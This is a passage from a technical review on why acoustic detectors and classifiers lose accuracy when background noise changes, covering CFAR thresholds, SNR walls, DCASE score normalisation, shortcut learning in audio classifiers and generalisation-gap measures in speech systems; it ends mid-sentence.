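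The longer study, *CFARnet*, also compared detection rates when false alarms had to stay at or below 1% at every noise setting. An ordinary network must then use the threshold its worst setting requires, which makes it miss targets in all the others. In noise with an unknown correlation between neighbouring samples, the penalised network had a slightly worse ROC curve than the ordinary one but detected more targets under this limit. Training it required simulated data with controlled noise, and equalising very low false-alarm rates across settings remained hard. Someone with recordings from five harbours could apply the penalty by comparing scores between them, but this would not guarantee anything about a sixth harbour.

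Later radar work has mostly built a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) into the structure of the detector. *Unfolding Target Detection with State Space Model* (2024) turns the steps of the CFAR procedure into a trainable network. It reports about a tenth of the false alarms of conventional CFAR methods at the same detection rate, and good results on datasets not used in training. *A Novel Radar Constant False Alarm Rate Detection Algorithm* (2025) trains parts of a signal-recovery algorithm but keeps the error in its output Gaussian, so the threshold can be calculated from an estimate of the error's variance.

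An ordinary network can also do well without any such structure, as *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) found. Cell-averaging CFAR, designed for a false-alarm rate of 0.001, had a rate of 0.0011 at two noise levels, one twice the other. The network's rate was about 0.00002 or less at both levels, far below the target, which is harmless. With enriched training data, the network outperformed the conventional method.

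### The SNR wall

Listening longer can restore some of the lost separability if the event lasts, as with a hovering drone. If the detector in the one-band example averaged nine independent clips, the standard deviation would shrink from 3 dB to 1 dB, and the AUC at the new site would be almost 1. However, when the noise level is uncertain, longer listening can only help so much with faint sounds.

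Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, analysed this limit for radios that look for unused channels. The simplest case is an energy detector, which averages the power of N samples and compares the result with a threshold. As N grows, the average approaches σ² if there is only noise of power σ², and σ² + P if there is also a signal of power P. The random error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so if σ² is known exactly, the detector can find any signal by averaging enough samples. A signal 10 dB weaker takes roughly 100 times as many.

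Now suppose the true noise power could be anywhere from σ²/ρ to ρσ², where σ² is the nominal value. To avoid false alarms in the loudest of these conditions, the threshold must be at least ρσ². In the quietest condition, a signal brings the average power to only σ²/ρ + P. The detector reports it reliably only if

σ²/ρ + P > ρσ², or P/σ² > ρ − 1/ρ.

The right-hand side is the SNR wall. For a noise power uncertainty of 1 dB either way, ρ = 10^0.1 = 1.259, and the wall is 1.259 − 0.794 = 0.465, or −3.3 dB. Below this SNR, a quiet background with a signal can have the same average power as a loud background without one. Taking more samples makes the measurement of that power more precise but doesn't help determine which of the two produced it.

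The number of samples a detector needs rises steeply as the SNR falls toward the wall. Suppose the detector must find 90% of signals with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the signal resembles random noise. At an SNR of −3 dB, a normal approximation gives about 144 independent samples if the noise power is known exactly and about 31,000 if it is uncertain by 1 dB. At −3.4 dB, just below the wall, about 170 samples are enough if the noise power is known exactly, but no number is enough with the 1 dB uncertainty.

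Assuming only 1 dB of uncertainty in the noise level would be optimistic outdoors. The sound level in the insect bands near Ithaca fell by about 10 dB in one evening. An energy detector allowing for 5 dB either way would have an SNR wall at +4.5 dB, so a sound would need almost three times the power of the nominal background to be detected reliably.

The formula makes strong assumptions: the detector uses only the total power, the noise keeps the same unknown power throughout, and the guarantee must hold for the worst value in the range. A network that recognises the shape of a call uses more than the total power, so the wall at ρ − 1/ρ does not apply to it, though it may have a different one. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016), in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, studied a detector that is immune to uncertainty about the noise power because it looks for correlations in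 the signal. They proved that it still has a wall if the noise may itself be correlated to an unknown degree. In acoustic terms, knowing how loud the background is does not suffice if its spectrum is uncertain.

The worst-case assumption can also be relaxed. Hammouda and Wallace (2012), in *Noise Uncertainty in Cognitive Radio Sensing*, propose avoiding the wall by modelling the uncertainty with a probability distribution. The distribution must fit the new environment, which is hard to check if nobody has recorded there yet.

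Measuring the noise on the spot is more direct. *SNR wall for energy detection* (Mariani, Giorgetti and Chiani, 2011) proved that there is no wall if the variance of the noise estimate shrinks as the observation time grows. Estimating the noise still carries a penalty, which *Effects of Noise Power Estimation on Energy Detection for Cognitive Radio Applications* (Mariani, Giorgetti and Chiani, 2011) gives as 5 · log₁₀(1 + 1/l) dB, where l is the time spent measuring noise alone divided by the time spent listening for the signal. The penalty is 1.5 dB for equal times and 0.2 dB when the noise measurement is ten times as long.

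This works only if the measured noise is the same noise that accompanies the signal. Measurements made in quiet water are a poor guide to the noise when a ferry passes. When the signal comes from a machine that never stops, the background can't be measured alone.

### One threshold for faults in several conditions

Since 2022, the machine-fault detection task of DCASE, an annual competition in sound analysis, has required entrants to find faults in both a source and a target domain with one threshold, without knowing which domain a test clip comes from. The domains differ in conditions such as the machine's speed or load, the microphone's position and the background noise. For each kind of machine, the training data contain 990 normal clips from the source domain, only ten from the target domain, and no faults. Since 2023, the final test has used kinds of machines that were absent from the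 development data.

In 2026, the organisers of DCASE Challenge Task 2 added a second microphone further from the machine (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*). It picks up more background noise relative to the machine's sound, so it can serve as a noise reference even when nobody can stop the machine.

Many entrants compute an embedding of each test clip and use its distance from the nearest normal training clip as the anomaly score. Because the training set has 990 normal clips from the source domain and only ten from the target domain, a normal target clip tends to be farther from its nearest neighbour than a normal source clip is, and so gets a higher score. *Handling Domain Shifts for Anomalous Sound Detection*, a review by Wilkinghoff, Fujimura and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the greater overlap between normal and faulty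 clips in the target domain from the difference in the best threshold there.

The official measure combines these effects, even though it consists of AUC values. The organisers compute each domain's AUC by comparing its normal clips with the faulty clips from both domains. Suppose a detector separates normal from faulty clips perfectly within each domain, but all target clips score higher than all source clips. With equal numbers of faults in each domain, the source AUC is 1, but the target AUC is only 0.5, because every normal target clip scores higher than every source fault. Rescaling the scores separately in each domain would raise the target AUC to 1 without adding any information about faults.

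This may explain part of a result from the 2026 baseline, an autoencoder. This is a network trained to reproduce normal sounds, and it scores each sound by its error in reproducing it. For one of the seven machine types in the development data, the AUC was 75.6% in the source domain and 37.9% in the target domain, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A second version used the same network but measured the error relative to its usual pattern in each domain and used the smaller of the two results. The target AUC rose to 53.2% and the source AUC to 77.3%.

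### Score normalisation

Score normalisation rescales a detector's outputs so that one threshold suits several conditions. It doesn't require retraining the detector or changing its input.

For machine faults, Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, divide the distance from a test clip x to each normal training clip y by the distance from y to its own nearest neighbour y₁:

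score(x) = min over y of d(x, y) / d(y, y₁).

Suppose neighbouring source clips are 0.02 apart and neighbouring target clips are 0.10 apart. Before division, a faulty source clip 0.05 from its nearest neighbour scores lower than a normal target clip 0.10 from its own. After division by the local spacing, the faulty clip scores 2.5 and the normal one scores 1.0. The method needs no domain labels and can score each test clip separately.

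The method was tested with five detectors on four years of DCASE data. A variant that subtracts the neighbour distance instead of dividing by it raised the average target score from 52.8% to 60.5% but lowered the source score from 65.0% to 62.4%. The score for both domains together rose from 58.2% to 62.0%. All the alternatives tested also lowered the source score, and a few combinations of detector and dataset became worse overall.

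The decline in the source domain can occur even when the detector separates source clips as well as before. In the one-band example, the DCASE measure gives an AUC of 0.99 for the old site and 0.86 for the new one. Subtracting the background changes both to 0.94 without changing the ranking of clips within either site. The old site's AUC was high partly because events at the new site were louder than they would have been against the old background.

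In *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration*, Mkrtchian (2026) aims more directly at equal false-alarm rates by replacing each score with its rank among the normal training scores of the domain that the clip most resembles. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, this reduced the average difference in false-alarm rates between the domains from 31 to 16 percentage points across 15 machines. The actual rate was about 21% because the test recordings differed from the training recordings even within a domain.

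Ten target clips are also very few to set a threshold with. If the threshold is the highest of n normal scores, a new normal clip from the same distribution exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1). That is 9% for ten clips, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would require at least 99 clips. Mkrtchian's method extrapolates to make up for the missing clips. On one toy car it overcorrected, raising the target AUC from 59% to 85% while the source AUC fell from 76% to 35%.

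A detector can also be useless even when its score distributions are equal across domains, just as it can be with CFAR. When Mkrtchian chose among methods only by how well the normal scores from the two domains matched, in three of five trials he chose one that barely detected faults. He had to add a check on labelled faults from other machines. The problem as a whole is far from solved. He reports that the best of 175 submissions in 2026 had an official score of 70.2, against 59.8 for a baseline.

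In speech activity detection, which marks the parts of a recording that contain speech, the recording itself can be used to correct the detector. *The SRI System for the NIST OpenSAD 2015 Speech Activity Detection Evaluation* (Graciarena, Ferrer and Mitra, 2016) deals with speech sent over noisy radio channels. The evaluation gave missed speech three times the weight of false alarms, so the ideal threshold on the log-likelihood ratio was ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. This threshold is ideal only if the scores are true likelihood ratios, which they rarely are on an unfamiliar channel.

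For each recording, their system fitted two or three bell curves to the scores and treated the highest one as speech. It computed the best threshold for those curves, averaged it with −1.10 to limit the damage from a bad fit, and shifted the scores to match. On new channels in the development data, the weighted error fell from 5.29 to 4.49. On familiar channels, where the standard threshold was already about right, the error rose from 1.84 to 1.89.

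The method suits speech because most recordings contain plenty of both speech and silence. If a week of hydrophone recordings contained no whales, the highest bell curve would probably describe boats, and the system would lower its threshold enough to detect them.

Score normalisation also cannot restore information missing from the embedding. If a new background moves normal and faulty clips to the same place in the embedding, as the review by Wilkinghoff and colleagues implies, rescaling the distances will not separate them.

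## Detectors that learned the background sound

Some detectors have learned to respond to the wrong sound, which is a separate problem from having the wrong threshold or too little information. If most of the training clips with a call come from one site with a constant hum, the hum predicts the label and the network may learn to respond to it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

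### A rule that ignores the call

Suppose 2,000 training clips come from two sites. Most of the clips with calls come from a site with a humming generator, and most of the clips without calls come from a quiet site. At a new site, a generator runs half the time, whether or not an animal is calling.

| | Training sites, hum | Training sites, no hum | New site, hum | New site, no hum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
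| Clips with a call | 900 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Empty clips | 100 | 900 | 500 | 500 |

A rule that reports a call whenever there is a hum is right for 1,800 of the 2,000 training clips, or 90%. It would also score about 90% on an in-domain test, because the held-out clips contain the same hum. At the new site, the rule is right half the time. Its AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.50, so changing the threshold cannot make it better than chance.

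A real network would probably use both the hum and the call. In the one-band example, the best threshold at the old site was 45 dB, with an error rate of 4.8%. Suppose the hum lies outside that band and accompanies the calls as in the table. Its presence then multiplies the odds of a call by nine, and its absence divides them by nine. The rule with the fewest errors reports a call above 43 dB when there is a hum and above 47 dB when there is none. This lowers the error rate at the training sites to 2.5%. At the new site, the same rule has an error rate of about 8%, while the plain 45 dB threshold would still have one of only 4.8%.

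Ordinary training therefore favours the shortcut, as does selecting models by their in-domain test scores. The problem is worse with fainter calls, because the two thresholds would be almost 8 dB apart instead of 4 if events averaged only 5.1 dB above the noise.

When a detector that learned to associate a background hum with calls fails at a new site, the cause is not covariate shift, because the probability of a call at a given sound level with a given hum differs between the training sites and the new one. Giving the detector the background level as a second input could turn a change of noise into covariate shift, but when the background is correlated with the label, that input also lets the detector predict calls from the background.

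Having most of the training sound come from one site is not enough to create a shortcut. Most of OrcaHello's training sound came from one hydrophone, but if that hydrophone supplied calls and empty clips in the same proportion as the others, its noise would not indicate whether a clip contained a call.

### Changing the background and nothing else

In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) built a benchmark that let them change a sound's background while keeping the background 8 dB quieter than the sound. They took 38 classes of foreground sound from five public datasets and gave each class four backgrounds. Coughs, for example, were mixed with wind, a vacuum cleaner, a thunderstorm or dripping water, and pig sounds with church bells, an idling engine, rain or a siren. Annotators rated the 50,116 mixtures and kept 16,378.

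The task is few-shot classification. A program receives one or five labelled examples of each of five classes and must sort 50 new clips into those classes. In the matched test, the new clips have the same backgrounds as the labelled examples of their class. In the other test, the new clips have different backgrounds, which may be ones that accompany another class.

The benchmark covers more than 20 algorithms. Prototypical networks assign a clip to the class with the nearest average embedding. Baseline fits a new last layer to the examples, and Baseline++ does the same but compares only the directions of embeddings. MAML adjusts the whole network to the examples, and Proto-LP classifies all the new clips together. These are some of the results with five examples per class, on a small four-layer network and on CLAP, a large network pre-trained to match sounds with text:

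| Algorithm and network | Matched backgrounds | Changed backgrounds | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks, small | 71.9% | 61.2% | 10.8 |
| Baseline, small | 75.8% | 63.1% | 12.7 |
| Baseline++, small | 65.2% | 59.2% | 6.0 |
| MAML, small | 69.1% | 64.9% | 4.2 |
| Prototypical networks, CLAP | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8.3 |
| Baseline++, CLAP | 95.3% | 86.6% | 8.7 |
| Proto-LP, CLAP | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.8 |

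With five examples per class, every algorithm lost between 1 and 21 points of accuracy on every network when the backgrounds did not match. With one example per class, prototypical networks on the small network lost only 2.3 points. Adding examples improved accuracy more when the backgrounds matched, which suggests that the program partly learned the backgrounds from them.

Thresholds and heavier masking cannot explain much of this, because the program only chooses between classes and the background is equally loud in both tests. The association between pigs and church bells came from the five labelled examples, since the test classes never appeared in training. Biologists who fit a small classifier to BirdNET embeddings from a few local clips run the same risk.

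When Abu Ayoub and colleagues removed the background from the new clips, accuracy was higher than with changed backgrounds but lower than with matched ones. If the background only interfered with detection, the clean clips should have been the easiest. However, the labelled examples had backgrounds and the clean clips did not, which may explain some of the gap.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues tested how background sound changes the embedding by comparing clean and mixed clips on the small network after training it with each of 15 algorithms. With prototypical networks, adding a background shortened the average embedding by 30%, from 83.3 to 58.7. Its direction barely changed, with the cosine similarity to the average clean clip of the same class falling from 0.938 to 0.928. This similarity fell by 0.025 or less for all 15 algorithms.

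The length matters to any method that measures distance. For a new clip q and a class average p at an angle θ,

‖q − p‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖p‖² − 2‖q‖‖p‖ cos θ,

so a shorter q changes the distance even if the angle stays the same. It also matters to an ordinary detector, because the weighted sum in its last layer shrinks with the embedding. If that sum is 4 for a clear call and the layer's constant is −2, the score is 0.88. Shortening the embedding by 30% lowers the score to 0.69.

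Abu Ayoub and colleagues conclude that methods that ignore the length of embeddings should resist changes of background. On the small network, Baseline++ did lose half as much accuracy as Baseline. But on CLAP it lost slightly more than prototypical networks, so the direction of those embeddings must also depend on the background. Even on the small network, a slight change in direction can reduce accuracy if two classes lie close together. The change in length is well established for that network, but it explains only part of the lost accuracy.

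A classifier does not always learn a shortcut from a correlation in its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) compares classifiers trained with and without a background sound that correlated with the target, for each of five target sounds. On test clips that contained the background, the classifiers trained with it had higher recall for four of the five targets. The fifth, dog barks paired with a clock, showed no evidence of a shortcut.

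### Right whales and their tags

Field recordings can have the same problem. In *Detection, communication, and individual identification with deep audio embeddings*, Tolkova, Klinck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could recognise individual North Atlantic right whales by their upcalls, the rising calls they use to keep in contact. They had 234 calls from 11 whales, recorded by suction-cup tags on the animals. They computed BirdNET embeddings of the calls and tested a linear classifier on each call after fitting it to all the others. It identified the correct whale for 84% of the calls. Always choosing the whale with the most calls would have been correct for 23%.

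But each whale's recordings came from a single tag in a particular environment. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure using only one second of noise from just before each call, and it identified the whale 79% of the time.

To remove this clue, they subtracted the average noise spectrum from each call, suppressed steady tones and sudden bangs, and set every spectrogram cell below a threshold to zero. They treated the noise clips in the same way and raised the threshold until the whale could no longer be identified from them. With subtraction alone, accuracy on the noise clips was still 65%. At the final threshold, accuracy was 24% on the noise clips and 66% on the calls. These figures are for calls sped up twelvefold, which brought them into the frequency range of birdsong and improved the results.

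The calls do seem to carry the whale's identity. But the drop from 84% to 66% does not measure the shortcut's effect, because the cleaning may also have removed detail from the calls. The tag may also still influence the 66%, because its microphone and position on the body filter the call itself, and subtracting the noise does not undo that filtering. Recording the same whales again with different tags would be a better test.

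### COVID-19 and recruitment

A shortcut can also come from how researchers recruit people. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers on detecting COVID-19 from respiratory sounds, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. They collected recordings from 67,842 people with PCR results, including 23,514 who had tested positive. When they split the participants at random, their best network reached an AUC of 0.846 from a spoken sentence and 0.809 from three coughs.

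Many participants came from the national testing service, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. As a result, 96% of infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of uninfected participants. Predicting infection from symptoms alone, without the recording, would give an AUC of 0.85.

The researchers then made a test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people in every combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and symptoms. The AUC fell to 0.619 for the sentence and 0.577 for the coughs. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from differences they had not measured, such as the recording environment, but their checks on this were inconclusive.

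Here the misleading clue was audible illness, not background noise. Symptoms are partly a real sign of COVID-19, but the recruitment exaggerated that link. In a simulated general population, a program using only symptoms and basic personal details had an AUC of 0.757, and adding audio raised it to 0.787.

### Tests for shortcuts

The simplest test uses only the background, which in speech recordings usually means the silences. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, predicted the diagnosis with almost 100% accuracy from silent segments of a widely used collection. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, extended the test to five other collections. For dysarthria, a speech disorder, silence gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.90, against 0.87 for the full recordings. That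 collection has only 15 speakers, so a test set of one fifth would contain about three. For one collection on Parkinson's disease, silence gave only 0.46, against 0.74 for the full recordings.

These studies trained new classifiers on the silences, as Tolkova and colleagues did with tag noise. Their results show that the background contains a usable clue, but a classifier trained on full recordings may not use it. In *Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals*, Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly. They trained classifiers to recognise individual birds by their songs and calls, then tested the classifiers on recordings from the same territories in which the bird was silent. The AUC was close to 0.70 for chiffchaffs recorded one day apart and at chance for tree pipits recorded weeks apart. A result at chance does not completely rule out reliance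 on the background, since a classifier may use it only in combination with a song.

To test whether classifiers relied on background sound, Stowell and colleagues mixed each song with background from another bird's territory. Performance fell sharply only for chiffchaffs within one season, and a better classifier removed that fall. However, the added background can mask the song, so a fall does not prove that a classifier relied on the original background. A stable score does not rule this out either, because the original background is still in the recording. A fairer comparison would add an equally loud background from the bird's own territory to a second copy of each song.

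Splitting the data by recording or site prevents clues peculiar to one place from inflating a detector's test score. In *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections*, accuracy was 0.70 when clips from the same recording could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.41 when they could not. Some of that difference may come from shared background sound and some from the same animals being on both sides. Han and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *Sounds of COVID-19* that putting the same people in the training and test sets inflated performance.

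Splitting data by site can't show whether a detector relies on clues that the sites share. In the hydrophone data of *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, a classifier identified the station only 16% of the time, against 5.6% by chance, but the same features also identified the hydrophone model well above chance. If stations on both sides of the split use the same hydrophone model, its response appears in both the training and test data. The COVID-19 study shows the problem more clearly. Coppock and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.800 on a test set that held out certain places, ethnic groups and first languages, and 0.818 on people who joined later. Only matching exposed the problem, and matching works only for differences that someone recorded.

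### Are shortcuts the main cause of failure?

Abu Ayoub and colleagues warn that a program relying on shortcuts may fail catastrophically when, for instance, a machine fault occurs in a different factory. Their benchmark shows that background associations alone can lower scores by ten points or more. However, its mixtures are artificial and leave out room effects and differences between recorders, so it cannot show how often shortcuts cause failures in the field.

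Noise can cause as many errors even when a detector has learned no shortcut. After cleaning their whale calls, Tolkova and colleagues added artificial noise unrelated to the whales' identities and refitted the classifier at each noise level, so any drop in accuracy came from lost information. Lowering the SNR from −10 to −20 dB reduced correct identifications from 54% to 28%. Keeping the same threshold when the noise changes can also cause many errors by itself, as in the one-band example.

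An engineer with plenty of labelled clips from the new site could separate these causes. Choosing the best threshold for that site would show how much of the loss came from the old threshold. Retraining on the new clips would estimate the error that remains because information is missing. The rest of the loss comes from what the detector learned at the old sites, which includes the effects of both shortcuts and too little training on the new noise. None of these studies measures all three on one detector in the field, so the claim that shortcuts are the main cause is unproven.

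How researchers collected the training data is a better guide to the risk that a detector has learned the background sound. Such shortcuts are a serious possibility when each label has its own recordings, such as one tag per whale, or patients recorded in a clinic and healthy volunteers recorded elsewhere. They are less likely when every site supplied calls and empty clips in similar proportions. If a detector trained on data balanced in this way fails at a noisier site, it makes sense to check the threshold and the SNR first.

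## How much performance falls across noise conditions

The simplest way to measure the loss is to test a detector in its old conditions and again in the new ones, then subtract. But the difference includes errors that even a detector built for the new conditions would make. In the one-band example, these errors made up 15 of the 28 percentage points lost, and the other 13 came from using a detector built for the old conditions.

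### Comparing with a model trained in the new conditions

Gonzalez, Alstrøm and May (2023), in *Assessing the Generalization Gap of Learning-Based Speech Enhancement Systems*, turned this correction into a general measure. Their task was speech enhancement, which means removing noise and echo from recorded speech. Besides the model under test, they train a reference model in the test conditions and use its score to split the drop in two:

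E_old − E_new = (E_old − E_ref) + (E_ref − E_new)

Here E_old and E_new are the tested model's scores in its own conditions and in the new ones, and E_ref is the reference model's score in the new ones. The first bracket is the change in difficulty, and the second is the generalisation gap. They express the gap as a percentage of the reference score and average it over F combinations of training and test data:

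G = 100 · (1/F) · Σ (E_new,i − E_ref,i) / E_ref,i

A gap of −20% means that the model achieves four fifths of what a model trained for those conditions would achieve.

Difficulty can vary a great deal between conditions. Gonzalez and colleagues trained Conv-TasNet, a network that works directly on the waveform, on five different combinations of speech, noise and rooms. They tested each version on new recordings from its own combination, and the average improvement in SNR ranged from 6.6 to 11.3 dB. A model moved from the easiest combination to the hardest would therefore appear to lose almost 5 dB, even if it did as well on the hardest as a model trained for it.

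In the main experiment, four kinds of network were trained on either one or four collections each of speech, noise and rooms, then tested on the collections left out. The training data totalled 30 hours in every case, so using four collections increased the variety but not the amount of audio. Unfamiliar noise was a fairly mild problem. After training on four noise collections, three of the four networks came within 5% of the reference model's SNR improvement. Unfamiliar speech reduced performance more. With one training collection, Conv-TasNet fell 68% short of the reference on a measure of intelligibility.

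When speech, noise and room were all unfamiliar, the gap in SNR improvement was 31% to 64% for models trained on one collection of each. For models trained on four, it was 17% to 32%, about half as large, even though this comparison was arguably stricter because its reference models specialised in the single collection left out.

A reference model needs many labelled recordings from the new conditions, and someone moving a detector there rarely has them. Most field studies therefore report only the raw drop in performance.

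### Four versions of the same speech

In the laboratory, researchers can create both the conditions and the reference models. Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification*, trained a network to identify speech as French, Spanish, German or Mandarin, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. They prepared four versions of the speech: clean, mixed with background conversation (babble), mixed with simulated wind, and clipped, as when a loud sound overloads a recorder. The babble and wind were mixed in at SNRs from −10 to 10 dB.

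Each model was trained on 4,500 utterances, all in one version. All the tests used the same list of utterances, so differences between the columns below come from the distortion, not from what people said. The figures are accuracies, with a statistical uncertainty of roughly ±1 percentage point.

| Training speech | Tested on clean | Tested on babble | Tested on wind | Tested on clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
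| Clean | 95.3% | 84.8% | 73.6% | 92.1% |
| Babble | 90.3% | 87.4% | 61.1% | 85.4% |
| Wind | 93.4% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Clipping | 94.8% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 92.9% |

The diagonal holds the in-domain results, and each is the reference score for its column. The babble-trained model drops from 87.4% in babble to 61.1% in wind, a fall of 26 points. A model trained on wind scores only 81.2% in wind, so about 6 of those points are due to wind being a harder condition, and the other 20 are the generalisation gap.

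In the other direction, performance does not drop: the wind-trained model scores 81.2% on wind and 82.6% on babble. It still scores almost 5 points lower on babble than the babble-trained model, a gap that comparing its own two scores would miss.

Both noises covered the same range of SNRs, so loudness does not explain this asymmetry. In-domain accuracy also does not show which training condition generalises best. The wind-trained model has the lowest in-domain score of the four, but it averages only 2.6 points below the reference on its three unfamiliar conditions. The average shortfall is 3.7 points for clean training, 5.7 for clipping and 10.9 for babble.

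Derrida and colleagues then trained models on three versions together, using 1,500 utterances from each, and tested them on the fourth. With ordinary training, average accuracy on the version left out was 85.8%, compared with 83.5% for models trained on only one of the other versions. Training on more versions did not always improve accuracy: on babble, the model trained only on clean speech reached 84.8%, while the one trained on clean speech, wind and clipping reached 81.8%.

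They compared ordinary training with two alignment methods, which train the network to produce similar embeddings in all the training conditions. One, based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), adds a penalty for differences between the conditions' average embeddings, computed after a nonlinear transformation. The other, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), trains a domain classifier alongside the main network and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. MMD averaged 85.8% and DANN 86.4%. The 0.6-point difference is weak evidence that DANN is better, especially as the uncertainties don't include variation between training runs.

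When clipping was the version left out of training, MMD reached 94.6%, above the 92.9% of the reference model, which was trained on clipping itself. A reference model shows only what one training set can achieve in the new conditions, and a more varied set from other conditions can sometimes do better.

### A system for 126 languages

Derrida and colleagues repeated the test with MMS-LID-126, a published system that recognises 126 languages. They added two conditions: LPC10, a speech codec that compresses heavily, and everyday background noise from a collection called DEMAND. The table gives accuracies on FLEURS, a collection of read speech. The last column shows ordinary training on a mixture of clean speech, babble and clipping. (These are the sources in the paper's results table, although its text lists wind instead of babble.)

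| Test condition | Published system | Trained in that condition | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.4% | 95.6% | 95.1% |
| Babble | 79.1% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Clipping | 90.1% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Wind | 96.1% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| LPC10 codec | 71.4% | 92.2% | 68.7% |
| Everyday noise | 84.2% | 89.4% | 88.9% |

The published system lost 17 points in babble and 25 on codec speech. Training in babble recovers about half of the babble loss, while training on codec speech recovers most of the codec loss. Codec speech still contains enough information to identify the language, but the published system had not learned to use it.

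Wind is the hardest condition for the small model but barely affects the large one. The drop in performance therefore depends on the model as well as the noise, so a ranking of conditions from one system may not hold for another.

Training on the mixture works very well for everyday noise even though the mixture contains none, probably because babble is similar. Training on babble alone already gives 88.2% on everyday noise. For the codec, the mixture leaves a gap of more than 23 points, and the retrained system does slightly worse than the published one. The alignment methods again make little difference, with MMD reaching 70.1% and DANN 68.6% on codec speech.

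General-purpose models have the same weakness. *EchoDistill* (2026) tested a large audio-language model, which answers questions about recordings, at an SNR of −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the wanted sound. The model's accuracy was 76.6% on clean recordings and about 17 points lower in the noise. Retraining recovered about a fifth of that loss. Some of the rest is probably due to information lost in the noise, which no training could recover.

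### Does in-domain accuracy predict accuracy in noise?

Derrida and colleagues conclude that in-domain accuracy does not reliably predict robustness. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained 40 networks from five families, each with between 20,000 and 37 million adjustable weights, to recognise short spoken commands. They plotted each network's accuracy on clean test speech against its accuracy on the same speech with noise at an SNR of 5 dB.

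The networks that did better on clean speech also tended to do better in noise. Researchers in image recognition call this pattern "accuracy on the line", because plotting one accuracy against the other gives points close to a straight line. After training on clean speech, the line accounted for 71% of the variation in noisy accuracy (R² = 0.71). The fit was good among the thirty best networks but started to worsen among the weakest. After training on noisy speech, R² rose above 0.87 and the line became flatter, so a small difference in clean accuracy no longer went with a large one in noise.

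The two findings are compatible because they concern different choices. Baranger and Maison compared different networks trained on the same data and facing the same shift, while Derrida and colleagues kept the network the same and changed its training data. An engineer can therefore reasonably start with in-domain scores when choosing between two networks trained on the same recordings, but not when choosing between two sets of training recordings.

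Baranger and Maison's own results illustrate the second case. These are the error rates of their best models:

| Test speech | Clean training | Noisy training | Noisy training, HuBERT features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, clean | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| With noise recordings used in training | 13.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| With new recordings of similar noise | 15.0% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| With noise from another collection | 12.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
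| Common Voice, a different speech collection | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |

Training with noise from vehicles, motors, explosions and gunshots cut errors in noise by half or more and slightly reduced them on clean speech from the same collection. But it almost doubled the error rate on Common Voice, where the speakers and recordings were unfamiliar. Choosing a model by its in-domain score would therefore have led to worse results on Common Voice. Using features from HuBERT, a large network pre-trained on speech, removed the increase on Common Voice.

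The model trained on clean speech also provides a rough check on how difficult the noise is. It did slightly better on noise from the other collection than on the noise used to train the other models, while the model trained with noise did worse. The rise from 4.8% to 6.1% therefore probably understates how much unfamiliar noise reduces performance.

Baranger and Maison also computed a robustness score, which is best read with caution. It compares the distance between a model's two accuracies before and after a change of training:

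R = average of (old distance / new distance) − 1

Suppose a model's accuracies on two tests fall from 95% and 90% to 88.1% and 88.0%. The model is worse on both tests, but the gap between the two accuracies has shrunk from 5 points to 0.1, which contributes a score of 49. This may be why training with environmental noise produced a robustness score of 30 on Common Voice even though accuracy fell.

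The ranking can change even among networks with the same training data. In the speech enhancement study, Conv-TasNet improved the SNR by 9.2 dB in familiar conditions, compared with 6.3 dB for a simple feedforward network. When speech, noise and room were all unfamiliar, the simple network did better, with an improvement of 3.8 dB compared with 3.1 dB for Conv-TasNet. After training on four collections each of speech, noise and rooms, Conv-TasNet was ahead again, with 6.2 dB compared with 5.2 dB. Four networks are too few to establish a pattern, but both studies suggest that in-domain rankings are more reliable after varied training.

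A close linear fit also doesn't measure how large the loss is. R² could be close to 1 even if every network lost 30 points in noise.

### One night of migrating birds

In the field, the causes of a loss are harder to separate. For example, Lostanlen and colleagues tracked a network's detection rate through a ten-hour night of recordings of migrating birds near Ithaca. The network found between 5% and 35% of the calls from dusk through much of the night, but its detection rate later rose quickly to as much as 75%. A biologist relying on its counts would greatly overestimate how much of the migration happened near dawn.

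By then the insects had gone quiet and the birds were calling more often. The more frequent calls affected the detection rate through training rather than directly, since the rate is a share of the calls that occur. Most of the training calls came from the later hours, so the average penalty mainly reflected late-night conditions, and training put little pressure on the network to learn how a call sounds among insects.

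A network trained on equal numbers of calls from each hour would help to separate the two causes. The remedies that Lostanlen and colleagues tried give indirect evidence. The first, per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), replaces the logarithm in the log-mel spectrogram. For energy E in frequency band f at time t, it computes

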